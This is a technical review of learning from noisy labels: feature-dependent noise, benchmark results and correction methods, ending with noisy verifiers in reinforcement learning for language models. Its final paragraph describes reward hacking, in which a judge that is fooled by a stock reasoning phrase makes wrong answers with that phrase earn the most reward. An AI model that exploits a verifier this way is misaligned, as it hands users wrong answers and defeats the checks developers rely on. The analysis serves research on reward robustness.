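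The average noise rate alone is not enough to tell which of these situations applies. The table describes four ways to place 100 wrong labels among 1,000 scans. Except where stated, it assumes that the classes are clear and the labels correct. It also assumes that the model is unrestricted and has enough data to learn the recorded probabilities.

| Where the 100 wrong labels fall | Share of labels wrong there | Extra mistakes on clean labels |
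|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all 1,000 scans | 10% | 0 |
| Among 250 clear positives | 40% | 0 |
| Among 190 clear positives | 53% | 190 |
| Among the positives in 500 scans with a 55% risk | 20% | 50 |

In the third case, the model predicts "negative" for a block of scans that any radiologist would call positive. This creates a decision boundary around the block that the clean labels don't have. In the fourth case, the model predicts the less likely class for all 500 scans, but the two classes are almost equally likely, so it gets 275 scans wrong instead of 225.

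No placement of the wrong labels can raise the true error much more than the third does. A classifier's recorded error differs from its true error by at most ε, the share of labels that are wrong. The classifier with the lowest recorded error therefore has a true error at most 2ε above the best classifier's, or 20 percentage points when 10% of labels are wrong. This limit holds for any kind of model, but only if it minimises the 0–1 loss on unlimited data. A network trained with cross-entropy on a finite sample can exceed it.

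### When the ranking survives

Feature-dependent noise can also change how examples rank by risk, even if both classes have the same flip rate. A high-risk patient with a blurred scan may be less likely to have a positive recorded label than a moderate-risk patient with a sharp scan. Menon and colleagues give conditions that prevent this.

- The flip rates depend on the features only through a score that puts examples in the order of their true risk.
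- Neither rate increases as the risk moves away from 50% in either direction.
- The difference ρ+ − ρ− never increases as the score rises.

With equal rates, the reason is that both factors on the right-hand side of this section's first equation grow in size as the risk moves away from 50%. With unequal rates, the third condition is essential. If patients with a 60% risk have ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.4, while those with a 70% risk have ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0, the recorded probabilities are 0.70 and 0.63, so the order reverses.

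Under all three conditions, the model that maximises AUC on the recorded labels also maximises it on the clean ones. Menon and colleagues consider this kind of noise a reasonable description of the errors of human annotators, who make most of their mistakes on hard cases. It does not describe errors caused by blur or anything else unrelated to the risk.

They tested this kind of noise on handwritten sixes and sevens from MNIST. They removed the images closest to the boundary, then flipped labels with a probability that was highest near it. A linear model trained with the squared loss was 98.7% accurate on clean test labels with 16% of the training labels flipped, 94.5% with 30% flipped, and 68.7% with 45% flipped. The Isotron, an algorithm that fits a linear score and a non-decreasing curve from score to probability, reached 98.6%, 95.7% and 80.9% at the same noise levels.

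### Five noise shapes on simulated data

In 2022, Oyen and colleagues compared label noise near class boundaries with label noise far from them. They drew two-dimensional points from up to ten Gaussian clouds, some overlapping and some well apart, with 100 training and 100 test points per class. They knew the class probabilities at every point, so they could choose which labels to flip.

| Shape | Points most likely to flip | New label |
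|---|---|---|
| Uniform-x | all equally | a wrong class, drawn by its probability at that point |
| Resampling | those least typical of their class | a wrong class, drawn by its probability |
| Inverse resampling | those most typical of their class | a wrong class, drawn by its probability |
| GapMin | those nearest a boundary | the most probable wrong class |
| GapMax | those farthest from a boundary | the most probable wrong class |

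They trained a network with two hidden layers of ten units five times at each noise level from 0 to 100%. GapMax did the most damage at low noise levels and caused the losses at 10% and 20% noise described earlier. Uniform-x was statistically indistinguishable from class-dependent noise, so in that comparison, choosing the new label by the features made no detectable difference as long as every point was equally likely to flip.

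GapMax is probably so harmful because it concentrates the flips. Oyen and colleagues argue that it is the worst case because it targets the points where the true class leads the runner-up by most, but that is not quite right for an unrestricted classifier with unlimited data. Flips scattered thinly over confident points don't change such a classifier's predictions, and no wrong label can cause more than two extra mistakes, wherever it falls. In Gaussian data, the ratio between the two leading class probabilities grows very quickly with distance from a boundary, so the outermost points can lose most of their correct labels while the average noise rate stays at 10%, as in the third row of the scan example.

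Oyen and colleagues repeated the test in five dimensions with up to 50 classes, and GapMax was again the worst at low noise levels. But the difference between feature-dependent and class-dependent noise seemed to shrink as the number of classes grew.

### The same comparison on photographs

The true class probabilities are unknown for the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so Oyen and colleagues used visual similarity instead. They converted each image to a code, with similar shapes getting nearby codes, and took the average code of each class as its centre. For class-dependent noise, they flipped the labels of a fixed share of each class to the one, two or five classes with the nearest centres. For feature-dependent noise, they applied the GapMax rule to each image's distances from the centres.

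They trained a 32-layer network without correction and with four methods: confident learning, co-teaching, mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, and symmetric cross-entropy, which adds a noise-tolerant term to the usual loss. Each cell of the table gives accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images under class-dependent noise, then under feature-dependent noise.

| Method | 20% wrong, one target class | 40%, one target | 60%, one target | 60%, two targets |
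|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.2, 76.9 | 58.9, 59.9 | 35.3, 35.9 | 40.6, 39.5 |
| Confident learning | 88.4, 88.6 | 83.4, 82.5 | 21.7, 32.1 | 73.1, 56.9 |
| Mixup | 90.6, 88.7 | 77.8, 76.1 | 12.3, 41.8 | 64.3, 53.6 |
| Co-teaching | 87.2, 87.2 | 67.8, 64.0 | 22.8, 28.8 | 43.3, 35.1 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 86.2, 87.3 | 57.4, 74.7 | 15.5, 24.0 | 42.9, 33.7 |

At 20% noise, results under class-dependent and feature-dependent noise differ by less than one point on average over the five rows. This is much weaker evidence that feature-dependent noise is especially harmful than the simulated data gave, and the paper's general conclusion depends heavily on the simulations. The difference is clearer on CIFAR-100 with five target classes. At 60% noise, uncorrected training reached 34.2% under class-dependent noise and 22.7% under feature-dependent noise, and mixup reached 48.2% and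 33.8%, respectively.

With 60% of labels wrong and one target class, which is past the 50% tipping point, class-dependent noise harmed all four methods more than feature-dependent noise did. A method that suppresses memorisation and learns the dominant pattern then learns the wrong class, which would explain why mixup scored 12.3% when uncorrected training scored 35.3%. Feature-dependent noise with the same average rate leaves some images with mostly correct labels. Class-dependent noise was also more harmful when Oyen and colleagues measured similarity with a pretrained network instead, where one version of confident learning reached 28.1% under class-dependent noise and 38.5% under feature-dependent noise.

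None of the four methods was best in every setting. On CIFAR-100 with 20% class-dependent noise and one target, confident learning reached 51.3% accuracy, compared with 57.4% for training without correction. Oyen and colleagues suggest that the network was too inaccurate on this dataset to tell wrong labels from right ones.

### When the wrong labels follow resemblance

*Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* describes a 2020 experiment that mislabeled images resembling another class. The researchers trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images in ten classes, and then trained a second network partly on the first one's softened probabilities, which show how strongly each image resembles other classes. They relabeled the most ambiguous images as the class each one resembled. For comparison, they flipped labels in whole clusters of similar images, a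 pattern they called locally concentrated noise. The table shows accuracy on clean test labels.

| Share of labels wrong | Uniform | Class-dependent | Locally concentrated | Feature-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91% | 91% | 90% | 89% |
| 25% | 90% | 89% | 85% | 80% |
| 45% | 88% | 86% | 70% | 67% |
| 65% | 85% | 47% | 50% | 48% |
| 75% | 81% | 21% | 35% | 43% |

Here, flipping labels near the boundary did great harm, which seems to contradict both Menon and colleagues' results on digits and the simulations. The likely explanation is that an ambiguous-looking image of a shirt still has only one correct label, so every changed decision there is a full mistake. Where Gaussian clouds overlap, a point near the boundary could belong to either class, so changing the decision adds little error. The flipping rule also chose the most ambiguous images outright instead of flipping a random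 minority of them, so most labels in that region were probably wrong.

Accuracy on a noisy validation set did not reveal the harm from feature-dependent noise. With 25% feature-dependent noise, the network scored 91% on validation labels with the same kind of errors but 80% on clean test labels. With 25% uniform noise, it scored 68% on the noisy validation labels and 90% on the clean test labels. Under feature-dependent noise, the network had learned the annotation errors along with the classes, so mistakes that matched those errors counted as correct in validation. More training data did not help with feature-dependent noise either. With 35% of labels wrong, training on the full set instead of a tenth of it raised accuracy from 82% to 89% under uniform noise, while accuracy under feature-dependent noise went from 77% to 76%.

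### Labels from degraded images

These kinds of synthetic noise depend on a rule that a researcher wrote, and real annotators may not follow it. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) produce label errors by making the examples harder to recognise. They blur an image, add fog or static, or reduce its contrast, then have four classifiers label the result. They record the answer of one classifier, chosen at random, as the label. For example, static can fill the gaps in a handwritten 5 so that a classifier reads it as an 8. For the census dataset Adult, they delete or distort entries and use five classifiers.

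The benchmark has 90 settings: 45 on CIFAR-10, with 8.3% to 75.0% of labels wrong; 30 on MNIST, with 5.9% to 71.5% wrong; and 15 on Adult, with 14.7% to 26.3% wrong. To check that the noise depends on the features, Islam and colleagues measure how far each example's label probabilities lie from the average for its class. This measure would be zero if the noise depended only on class, and it was positive in every setting. It often stopped rising under severe damage, when many images became hard in the same way.

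They also compared the labels with those in CIFAR-10H, a set of images that many people labelled. They used total variation distance, which is 0 for identical label probabilities and 1 for probabilities with no overlap. At about 19% noise, the distance was 0.227 for images with added snow and 0.301 for an older benchmark in which imperfect classifiers label undamaged images. At about 48% noise, it was 0.486 for images with reduced contrast and 0.742 for the older benchmark. The labels for images with mild weather effects and mild digital damage were closest to the human labels. However, people had seen only undamaged images, so the comparison cannot show how they would label badly damaged ones.

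Islam and colleagues then trained networks on the undamaged CIFAR-10 images with these labels. The table compares the accuracy of plain training, co-teaching and DivideMix on clean test labels, averaged over three runs. DivideMix treats images with suspiciously high losses as unlabelled. The last column gives the class that gained the most labels and how much its share of the dataset rose.

| Source of the labels | Labels wrong | Plain training | Co-teaching | DivideMix | Class that gained most |
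|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect classifiers, undamaged images | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% | 57.8% | truck, +8 points |
| Reduced contrast | 47.3% | 59.1% | 42.8% | 45.2% | cat, +19 points |
| Gaussian static | 49.2% | 60.6% | 44.9% | 45.8% | frog, +22 points |
| Coarse pixels | 58.2% | 46.5% | 27.1% | 37.0% | truck, +20 points |
| Frosted-glass blur | 64.6% | 41.2% | 21.4% | 29.9% | frog, +30 points |

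At nearly equal noise rates, co-teaching beat plain training on the older benchmark but lost to it by 16 points on the labels from low-contrast and static-filled images. Co-teaching relies on wrong labels being harder to fit. With Gaussian static, only 24% of the images labelled "frog" were frogs. When so many different images share one wrong label, a network can learn to predict "frog" early, so the wrong labels have small losses. Co-teaching still did worse after the removal of every image that any of the four classifiers had mislabelled before the damage. It reached 46.4% on the remaining images with static, against 58.7% for plain training.

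The DivideMix results are harder to interpret because the method trailed plain training by about 13 to 15 points even when only 10 to 12% of labels were wrong. Its poor scores at high noise may be due as much to its setup as to the kind of error. At about 20% noise, co-teaching did well on both benchmarks, with 84.3% on labels from snow-covered images and 82.3% on the older benchmark. The choice of classifiers also affects which class receives the wrong labels. Islam and colleagues trained networks only on CIFAR-10, so the failures may look different on other data.

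## What can be done about feature-dependent noise

Suppose radiologists recorded 70 of every 100 scans with the same features as positive. If every label is right, 70% of these patients are ill. If the radiologists miss 30% of ill patients with these features and raise no false alarms, all of these patients are ill. If they miss nobody but mark 70% of healthy patients with these features as ill, all of these patients are healthy. The miss rate and false-alarm rate sum to less than 1 in each case, and the recorded labels are the same in all three.

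The other scans narrow the choice under class-dependent noise, because the same two flip rates apply to all of them, but they don't help under feature-dependent noise, because every kind of scan can have its own rates. Zhu and colleagues show that any clean probabilities at x reproduce the recorded probabilities exactly when paired with a transition matrix in which every row equals η̃(x), as if annotators ignored the true class. More data therefore makes the estimate of η̃ more precise without reducing the uncertainty about η. With ten classes, the recorded labels at x supply 9 independent numbers, while the clean probabilities and the matrix contain 99 unknowns.

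Several labels per example can help. With two classes, the unknowns at x are η, ρ+ and ρ−. If three annotators label each scan independently, with the same flip rates, the shares of scans with zero, one, two and three positive labels give three independent numbers, enough to solve for the three unknowns. According to *InstanT* (2023), three labels are necessary and sufficient whenever the matrix at x is invertible. But the calculation also needs more than one class to be possible at x. If all patients with these features have the same true state, the three labels come from a single row of the matrix, and the developer still can't tell sick patients whom annotators label correctly 70% of the time from healthy patients whom they mislabel 70% of the time.

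A developer with one label per example has to add an assumption about the noise. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) lists an upper limit on the flip rates as one of the assumptions in use. If neither rate ever exceeds 0.3, a recorded probability above 0.65 means η is above 1/2, and one below 0.35 means η is below 1/2. The 70 scans in 100 are then enough to make the decision, but not to find the exact risk. Between 0.35 and 0.65, η could be on either side of 1/2. The developer also can't use the noisy labels to confirm that the limit is right.

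### Relative signal strength

Zhu and colleagues worked out what a method can guarantee without such assumptions. The guarantee rests on the relative signal strength mentioned earlier, which compares the lead of the most probable class before and after the noise:

M(x) = minⱼ (maxᵢ η̃ᵢ − η̃ⱼ) / (maxᵢ ηᵢ − ηⱼ),

where 0/0 counts as infinite. Suppose the clean probabilities of three classes are (0, 1, 0) and the recorded ones are (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). The middle class leads the others by 1 under clean labels, and by 0.3 and 0.5 under recorded labels. The smallest ratio is 0.3, so the signal strength is 0.3. If the recorded labels favour a different class from the clean ones, that class's recorded lead over itself is zero, and so is the signal strength.

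With two classes, the signal strength is (η̃ − 1/2)/(η − 1/2), or zero if that is negative. If labels in both classes flip at the same rate ρ(x), it equals 1 − 2ρ(x), which is 0.96 for sharp scans with 2% of labels wrong and 0.4 for blurred ones with 30% wrong. It can exceed 1. If annotators always record the more likely class for patients with a 60% risk, 40% of those labels are wrong, but the signal strength is 5, so the best decision is easier to learn from these labels than from clean ones.

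Now consider all problems with c classes in which the signal strength exceeds some κ for all but a share w of cases. For any learning method, Zhu and colleagues prove, at least one of these problems leaves its expected error above the lowest possible by

w(c − 1)/c, plus a term proportional to 1/(κ√n),

where n is the number of training examples. The proof puts the share w at a single point where the recorded label is always class 1 and the true class could be any of the c classes. The training data are identical in all c versions of this problem, so whatever the method predicts there is wrong in c − 1 of them. No amount of data removes this part of the error.

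They also prove an upper limit for noise-ignorant training, meaning here the choice of the classifier with the fewest mistakes on the recorded labels. Its expected excess error is at most

w, plus a term proportional to √(V/n)/κ, ignoring logarithmic factors,

where V measures how rich the set of available classifiers is. That set must include the best classifier for the recorded labels. With ten classes, w = 4% and unlimited data, no method can guarantee an excess error below 3.6 points, and noise-ignorant training guarantees at most 4. With two classes the figures are 2 and 4, so "nearly" optimal can mean a factor of two. The gap exists because a learner that knew where the signal was weak could guess at random there, which is an unrealistic thing to know.

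In a variant of the theorem, Zhu and colleagues assume that cases with a weak but positive signal are rare. The unavoidable part of the error is then exactly the share of cases where the best decision under clean labels differs from the best decision under recorded labels. The rest of the error shrinks more slowly as n grows.

### Why corrections can still help

"Nearly optimal" describes performance on the worst problem in a very large set, when the developer knows nothing about which one they face. Extra knowledge rules out some of those problems. In the earlier example of the clinic that misses 40% of true cases, 42 positive files in 100 could mean a 42% risk with perfect records, or a 70% risk with records that miss 40% of cases. A developer who knows the flip rates can rule out the first possibility and correct a mistake that would be unavoidable under the theorem's assumptions.

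The theorem also assumes a learner that minimises the 0–1 loss over a limited set of classifiers. A large network trained with cross-entropy does not meet this assumption. It can memorise wrong labels, and V is then so large that the upper limit guarantees nothing. *NCSAM* (Xu, Deng and Pang, 2026) lists accuracies under synthetic feature-dependent noise, most of them copied from an earlier paper.

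| Method | CIFAR-10, 40% wrong | CIFAR-10, 60% | CIFAR-100, 40% | CIFAR-100, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 67.6% | 43.8% | 43.2% | 24.4% |
| Forward correction | 79.4% | 66.6% | 42.8% | 27.9% |
| Co-teaching | 73.0% | 62.5% | 23.2% | 12.6% |
| DivideMix | 95.1% | 85.5% | 76.1% | 46.7% |

DivideMix gains 27 points over plain training in the first column. A gain this large suggests that most of the damage to the plain network came from memorisation rather than a change in the best decisions, because a method that learns only from the recorded labels has no general way to undo such a change.

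### Ordinary training on pretrained features

If the harm comes mostly from memorisation, a model that can't memorise may need no correction. Zhu and colleagues tested this on human errors using CIFAR-N, which contains the training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (50,000 each) with labels from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Three people labelled each CIFAR-10 image, and *Layer-Aware Influence for Online Data Valuation Estimation* (2025) describes three versions of the resulting labels. "Aggregate" takes the majority vote and has 9.0% of labels wrong. "Random" takes one person's label and has about 17% wrong. "Worst" takes a wrong label if any of the three people gave one, and has 40.2% wrong. CIFAR-100N has a single version with 40.2% wrong. The test labels are clean.

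Zhu and colleagues used DINOv2, a large network trained on images without labels, to extract features from each image. They then fitted a logistic regression to the recorded labels as if all were correct, choosing its settings by cross-validation on the same noisy labels. The table compares this method with the same linear model on other features and with the public CIFAR-N leaderboard as of May 2024, when ProMix ranked first on most versions.

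| Method | CIFAR-10, clean labels | Aggregate | Random 1 | Worst | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model on DINOv2 features | 99.25% | 98.69% | 98.80% | 95.71% | 83.17% |
| ProMix | – | 97.65% | 97.39% | 96.34% | 73.79% |
| DivideMix | – | 95.01% | 95.16% | 92.56% | 71.13% |
| Linear model on features learned from CIFAR-10 images | 92.48% | 91.78% | 91.66% | 87.84% | 57.95% |
| Linear model on raw pixels | 41.37% | 40.73% | 40.41% | 38.43% | 16.61% |

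Ignoring the noise beat every leaderboard method except on Worst, where ProMix was 0.63 points ahead. But the linear model had an advantage, because DINOv2 was trained on a vast number of other images. With features learned from the CIFAR-10 images alone, the linear model scored below all four leaderboard methods that the paper lists. The experiment shows that noise lowers a linear model's accuracy only slightly when its features are good, but not that ignoring noise beats correcting it when both start from the same features. The sigmoid loss, one of the symmetric losses described earlier, reached 96.66% on Worst with the DINOv2 features, which is better than both cross-entropy and ProMix. On CIFAR-100N, though, it was about a point worse than cross-entropy.

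The features have to stay fixed. When Zhu and colleagues trained all the weights of a smaller DINOv2 network after fitting the linear model, accuracy rose from 96.1% to 98.2% with clean labels but fell from 91.1% to 67.4% with the Worst labels.

### What the 40% of wrong labels changed

Human errors did more harm than uniform noise at the same rate. The linear model on DINOv2 features reached 99.1% accuracy with 40% of labels flipped uniformly, but 95.7% with the Worst labels. To see how often the human errors changed the best decision, Zhu and colleagues trained one linear model on clean labels and another on the Worst labels, and used their outputs as estimates of η and η̃. They conjecture that the signal strength is zero for at most about 4% of images, which is consistent with the 3.5-point loss between clean and Worst labels.

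The 4% figure is plausible because most of the wrong labels were individual annotators' mistakes, and the majority vote was wrong for only 9% of images. The true class can also be the most common label even if fewer than half of annotators choose it. But 4% is still an estimate from two fitted models, which may disagree because of sampling error or agree because both lack information that the features leave out.

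Good features don't correct the probabilities of the recorded labels, so a model fitted to the Worst labels can be only 60% confident about an obvious horse.

Researchers were still using CIFAR-N in November 2026, when *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* tested an error-detection method on it. On the milder CIFAR-10N versions, the 2024 results are within 0.6 points of what clean labels give with the same features, so there is little room left for improvement. On CIFAR-100N the difference is almost 10 points. Developers without a suitable pretrained network can still get part of the benefit by pretraining on their own images. *Pre-train to Gain* (2025) reports that this raised accuracy by 4–6% on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N.

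### Building each matrix from parts

Forward correction and reweighting would work under feature-dependent noise if the developer knew the matrix E(x) for each example. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Part-dependent Label Noise*, estimate it by assuming that annotators' mistakes depend on the parts of an image. Each part has its own transition matrix, and the image's matrix is a weighted average of them. Suppose annotators mistake trucks for cars 10% of the time with one part and 50% of the time with another. For an image weighted 70% to the first part and 30% to the second, the estimated flip rate is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 22%.

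The method needs only noisy data. A network trained on the noisy labels converts each image to a list of numbers, and a factorisation splits these lists into a few shared parts and, for each image, non-negative weights that sum to 1. Xia and colleagues then look for anchor points, images that almost certainly belong to a given class. At an anchor point, the probabilities of the recorded labels are one row of E(x), as in the estimate by Patrini and colleagues described earlier. With at least as many anchor points per class as there are parts, they can solve for each part's matrix and combine these into a matrix for every image, using the image's weights.

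The method assumes that anchor points exist and that the weights used to reconstruct an image from its parts also determine how much each part contributes to mislabeling. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions may be too strong, and add a correction term, learned during training, that adjusts the matrices. On CIFAR-10 with 50% synthetic noise, their method beat the others they tested by almost 10 points.

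Their procedure for generating that noise draws each image's flip rate at random around a chosen average and uses the image only to pick the wrong class. Errors therefore aren't concentrated on hard images, which makes the noise less demanding than its name suggests. Zhu and colleagues applied the procedure to CIFAR-10 and compared the part-based method with their linear model on DINOv2 features.

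| Labels wrong | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-dependent matrices | 79.0% | 76.1% | 72.3% | 58.6% | 54.0% |
| Linear model on DINOv2 features, noise ignored | 99.1% | 98.9% | 98.2% | 93.4% | 74.7% |

Most of the gap comes from the better features. The linear model's own drop between 40% and 50% noise is more informative. The recipe probably sends most of an image's errors to one or two wrong classes, and if they all go to one class, that label becomes more likely than the true one once the noise rate passes 50%.

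Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, replace the assumption about parts with a looser one, that similar images have similar transition matrices. This is reasonable when the noise comes from blur or lookalike classes. It fails where a small detail, such as a faint shadow on a scan, changes how annotators label the image.

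### Confidence scores

Annotators often know which of their labels are doubtful. Berthon, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible*, attach to each label a score r, the probability that the label is correct. With two classes, exact scores would settle the matter. If 60% of scans at x have a positive label, positive labels there are right 90% of the time and negative labels 75% of the time, then

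η = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.64.

In practice each example has one label and one score, so Berthon and colleagues have to fill in the rest. For the recorded class i, the chance that a true member of the class keeps its label is

Eᵢᵢ(x) = r η̃ᵢ(x)/ηᵢ(x).

The method estimates η̃ with a network trained on the noisy labels. It estimates η with the classifier still in training and updates this estimate after each pass through the data. For each class other than the one the annotator recorded, it uses the average over examples recorded in that class. It divides the remaining probability among the wrong classes in fixed proportions estimated from anchor points. This produces a matrix for each example, which can be used for forward correction.

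With fixed proportions, the image can affect how often annotators err but not which wrong class they choose. This assumption suits two bird species that differ only in the tail, which some photographs hide. It fits the benchmark by Islam and colleagues less well, because labels there shifted towards "cat" when images lost contrast and towards "frog" when static covered them.

The quality of the confidence scores matters more. Berthon and colleagues suggest that getting them takes no extra work when a network does the labelling, because its output is already a probability. But an overconfident network gives high scores to its mistakes, and the correction then treats those labels as reliable. The correction also depends partly on the classifier being trained, so an early error in η can persist.

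### Selecting examples by their loss

Sample selection does not need the matrix. *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) builds on the small-loss selection described earlier. It fits a mixture of two distributions to the losses and treats the examples in the high-loss group as unlabelled. It then uses semi-supervised learning, which trains on labelled and unlabelled examples together. The network's predictions refine the labels in the low-loss group and supply guesses for the rest. As in co-teaching, two networks train side by side, and each uses the other's division of the data.

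Sample selection can train a very good classifier from noisy data alone, as the table from *NCSAM* shows. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, notes that selection doesn't assume class-dependent noise but can perform considerably worse when the noise is feature-dependent. Co-teaching's poor CIFAR-100 scores in the *NCSAM* table are consistent with this.

Selecting the examples with the smallest losses can work poorly under feature-dependent noise, partly because it favors regions where the labels are clean. Berthon and colleagues built a dataset of three concentric rings, one per class, in which the labels at the bottom were nearly always right and those at the top nearly always wrong. After ten passes through the data, the half with the smallest losses came mostly from the bottom. Training on the selected examples therefore gives the network a different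 mix of cases from the one it will be used on. With the radiologist's scans, selection would keep the sharp images and drop the blurred ones, even those with correct labels.

Another reason is that plausible errors have low losses. In Islam and colleagues' noisiest settings, the two groups of losses merged, so the mixture could not separate them. Their results reported earlier came from networks trained on the undamaged images, but a hospital's model would train on the same poor scans that the radiologists saw. When the networks trained on the low-contrast images instead, Co-teaching fell from 42.8% to 22.1%, and plain training from 59.1% to 51.4%.

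Selection also has to happen early, because the loss is less useful once a network has fitted the wrong labels. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* describes networks trained until they reproduced 99–100% of their wrong labels. On the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, the loss of these networks distinguished wrong labels from right ones with an AUC of 0.73 to 0.76 at best. The paper instead looks at which weights an example's label would cause the network to change, regardless of the size of the change. It flags the example if the pattern fits better when the label is switched to the closest other class. This method had an AUC of 0.94 to 0.96, and retraining without the flagged examples raised accuracy by 11.5 points on average over 22 settings.

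It more often misses the kind of error most likely to change the best decision. On CIFAR-100N, it found 54% of the wrong labels that came from an unrelated group of classes, but only 28% of those that confused similar classes.

### A small clean set

Hospitals often have many labels that software extracted from reports and a few that experts checked. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* gives a method for combining the two when there are two classes. The smaller dataset must include both the clean and the recorded label of each example. The method assumes that the flip rates ρ+(x) and ρ−(x) sum to less than 1 everywhere, that they are the same in both datasets, and that few cases have a risk close to 50%.

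The developer can estimate η̃(x) well from the large dataset and the flip rates from the audited one. Together, these estimates give each x its own value of the shifted cut-off derived earlier for class-dependent noise. A scan whose η̃ is clearly above its cut-off gets a positive label, whatever label its file records. Scans too close to the cut-off stay undecided, and the developer can either send the most informative of them to experts or give them provisional labels that are redrawn during training. The final classifier trains on the relabelled data.

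The new labels are best decisions, not true states, so the final model can classify patients but can't estimate their risk.

The main danger is what the paper calls negative transfer, in which the combined data give a worse classifier than the clean data alone. Flip rates that vary with x are hard to estimate from few audited cases. If the audit contains 10 blurred scans of sick patients and the true ρ+ is 0.3, the estimate has a standard error of 14 percentage points. An error that large moves the cut-off by 7 points for every blurred scan in the large dataset. A margin around the cut-off prevents many of these mistakes but leaves more scans undecided.

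The audited files can include a larger share of blurred scans than the full dataset, because the method allows the mix of features to differ. But if experts recheck only files that somebody already doubted, the flip rates measured on them will be too high for the rest of the dataset, and the method will overturn correct labels.

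## Noisy rewards and model-made labels

Language models now learn much of their mathematics and programming from labels that software assigns during training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to a question, and a verifier gives each one a reward of 1 if it looks right and 0 if it looks wrong. The verifier compares mathematical results with a reference answer and runs unit tests on code, which check that it gives the expected output for certain inputs. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

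Verifiers make mistakes. Tests miss bugs, and a program that compares text may reject a fraction written in an unexpected form. In this section, FPR is the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer and FNR the chance that it rejects a correct one, so they play the roles of ρ− and ρ+. If an answer's true reward is r, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that its expected recorded reward is

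FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR)r.

This is the two-class equation for η̃ with r in place of η. A correct answer receives an average reward of 1 − FNR and a wrong one receives FPR, so correct answers receive more on average whenever FNR + FPR < 1.

Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 60% of correct ones. A classifier trained on its verdicts, with the usual cut-off of 1/2, would call every answer wrong, because even correct answers are accepted only 40% of the time. Reinforcement learning compares answers with each other instead of using a cut-off. Correct answers are still accepted more often than wrong ones, so always answering correctly earns the highest average reward. A clinic can rank its patients under class-dependent noise for the same reason. The two rates can even differ between questions, because the model's answers are compared only with other answers to the same question.

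### Slower learning, and sometimes a lower ceiling

Most of this research uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each question. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how much training raises or lowers that answer's probability.

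Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how the probability p of a wrong answer changes under GRPO. In their simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, its rate of change is

−k (J/σ) p²(1 − p)², with J = 1 − FPR − FNR,

where k is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the recorded rewards. If J is positive, p falls towards zero however noisy the verifier is, so the noise affects only the speed. If J is zero, nothing systematic happens. If J is negative, the model learns to answer wrongly.

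To test this, they trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipped the verifier's verdicts at fixed rates. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt. The table shows averages over five runs after 1,410 training steps.

| J | FPR | FNR | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
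| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.2% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the runs were too short to show whether noisy training eventually catches up.

The two rows with J = 0.3 suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues link this to their formula for late training, but that formula predicts the opposite, with errors disappearing faster when there are no false negatives. The start of training, when the model is right 13% of the time, gives a better explanation. A verifier that rejects 70% of correct answers then gives few rewards, so σ is small and J/σ is 1.6. A verifier that accepts 70% of wrong answers rewards most attempts, and J/σ is only 0.7. Each reward is therefore more informative about the answer when rewards are rare.

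Noise can also lower the final accuracy. Developers often add a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting version. Training then settles where the effect of the rewards balances the effect of the penalty. Noise weakens the effect of the rewards, and El Mansouri and colleagues prove that training then settles at a lower accuracy. In their formula, if the starting model is right 20% of the time and the penalty weight is 1, accuracy settles at about 68% with a perfect verifier and 45% with FPR = FNR = 0.2. Rad and colleagues find the same effect in their own equations, but they ran their experiments without the penalty. The claim that noise only slows learning holds for training without a KL penalty.

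El Mansouri and colleagues also estimate the flip rates and use them to correct the training signal. With existing reward models as noisy verifiers, this raised accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points on mathematics and 1.5 on code. If the rates are constant, subtracting FPR from each reward and dividing by J would have no effect under GRPO, because GRPO's reward normalization cancels it exactly. A correction for constant rates can only change how strongly the rewards update the model. That matters when a penalty opposes the rewards, but otherwise it is much like raising the learning rate.

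### Errors that depend on the answer

The optimum moves when the verifier's mistakes depend on what the answer contains. El Mansouri and colleagues mention language-model judges that accept wrong solutions because they include a phrase like "Let's solve this step by step". Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers, 10% of ordinary wrong answers and 95% of wrong answers with the phrase. If 2% of wrong answers contain it, the overall FPR is 11.7% and J is 0.78, so the verifier looks good. But wrong answers with the phrase earn 0.95 on average and correct answers earn 0.90, so the best strategy is to answer wrongly and include the phrase.

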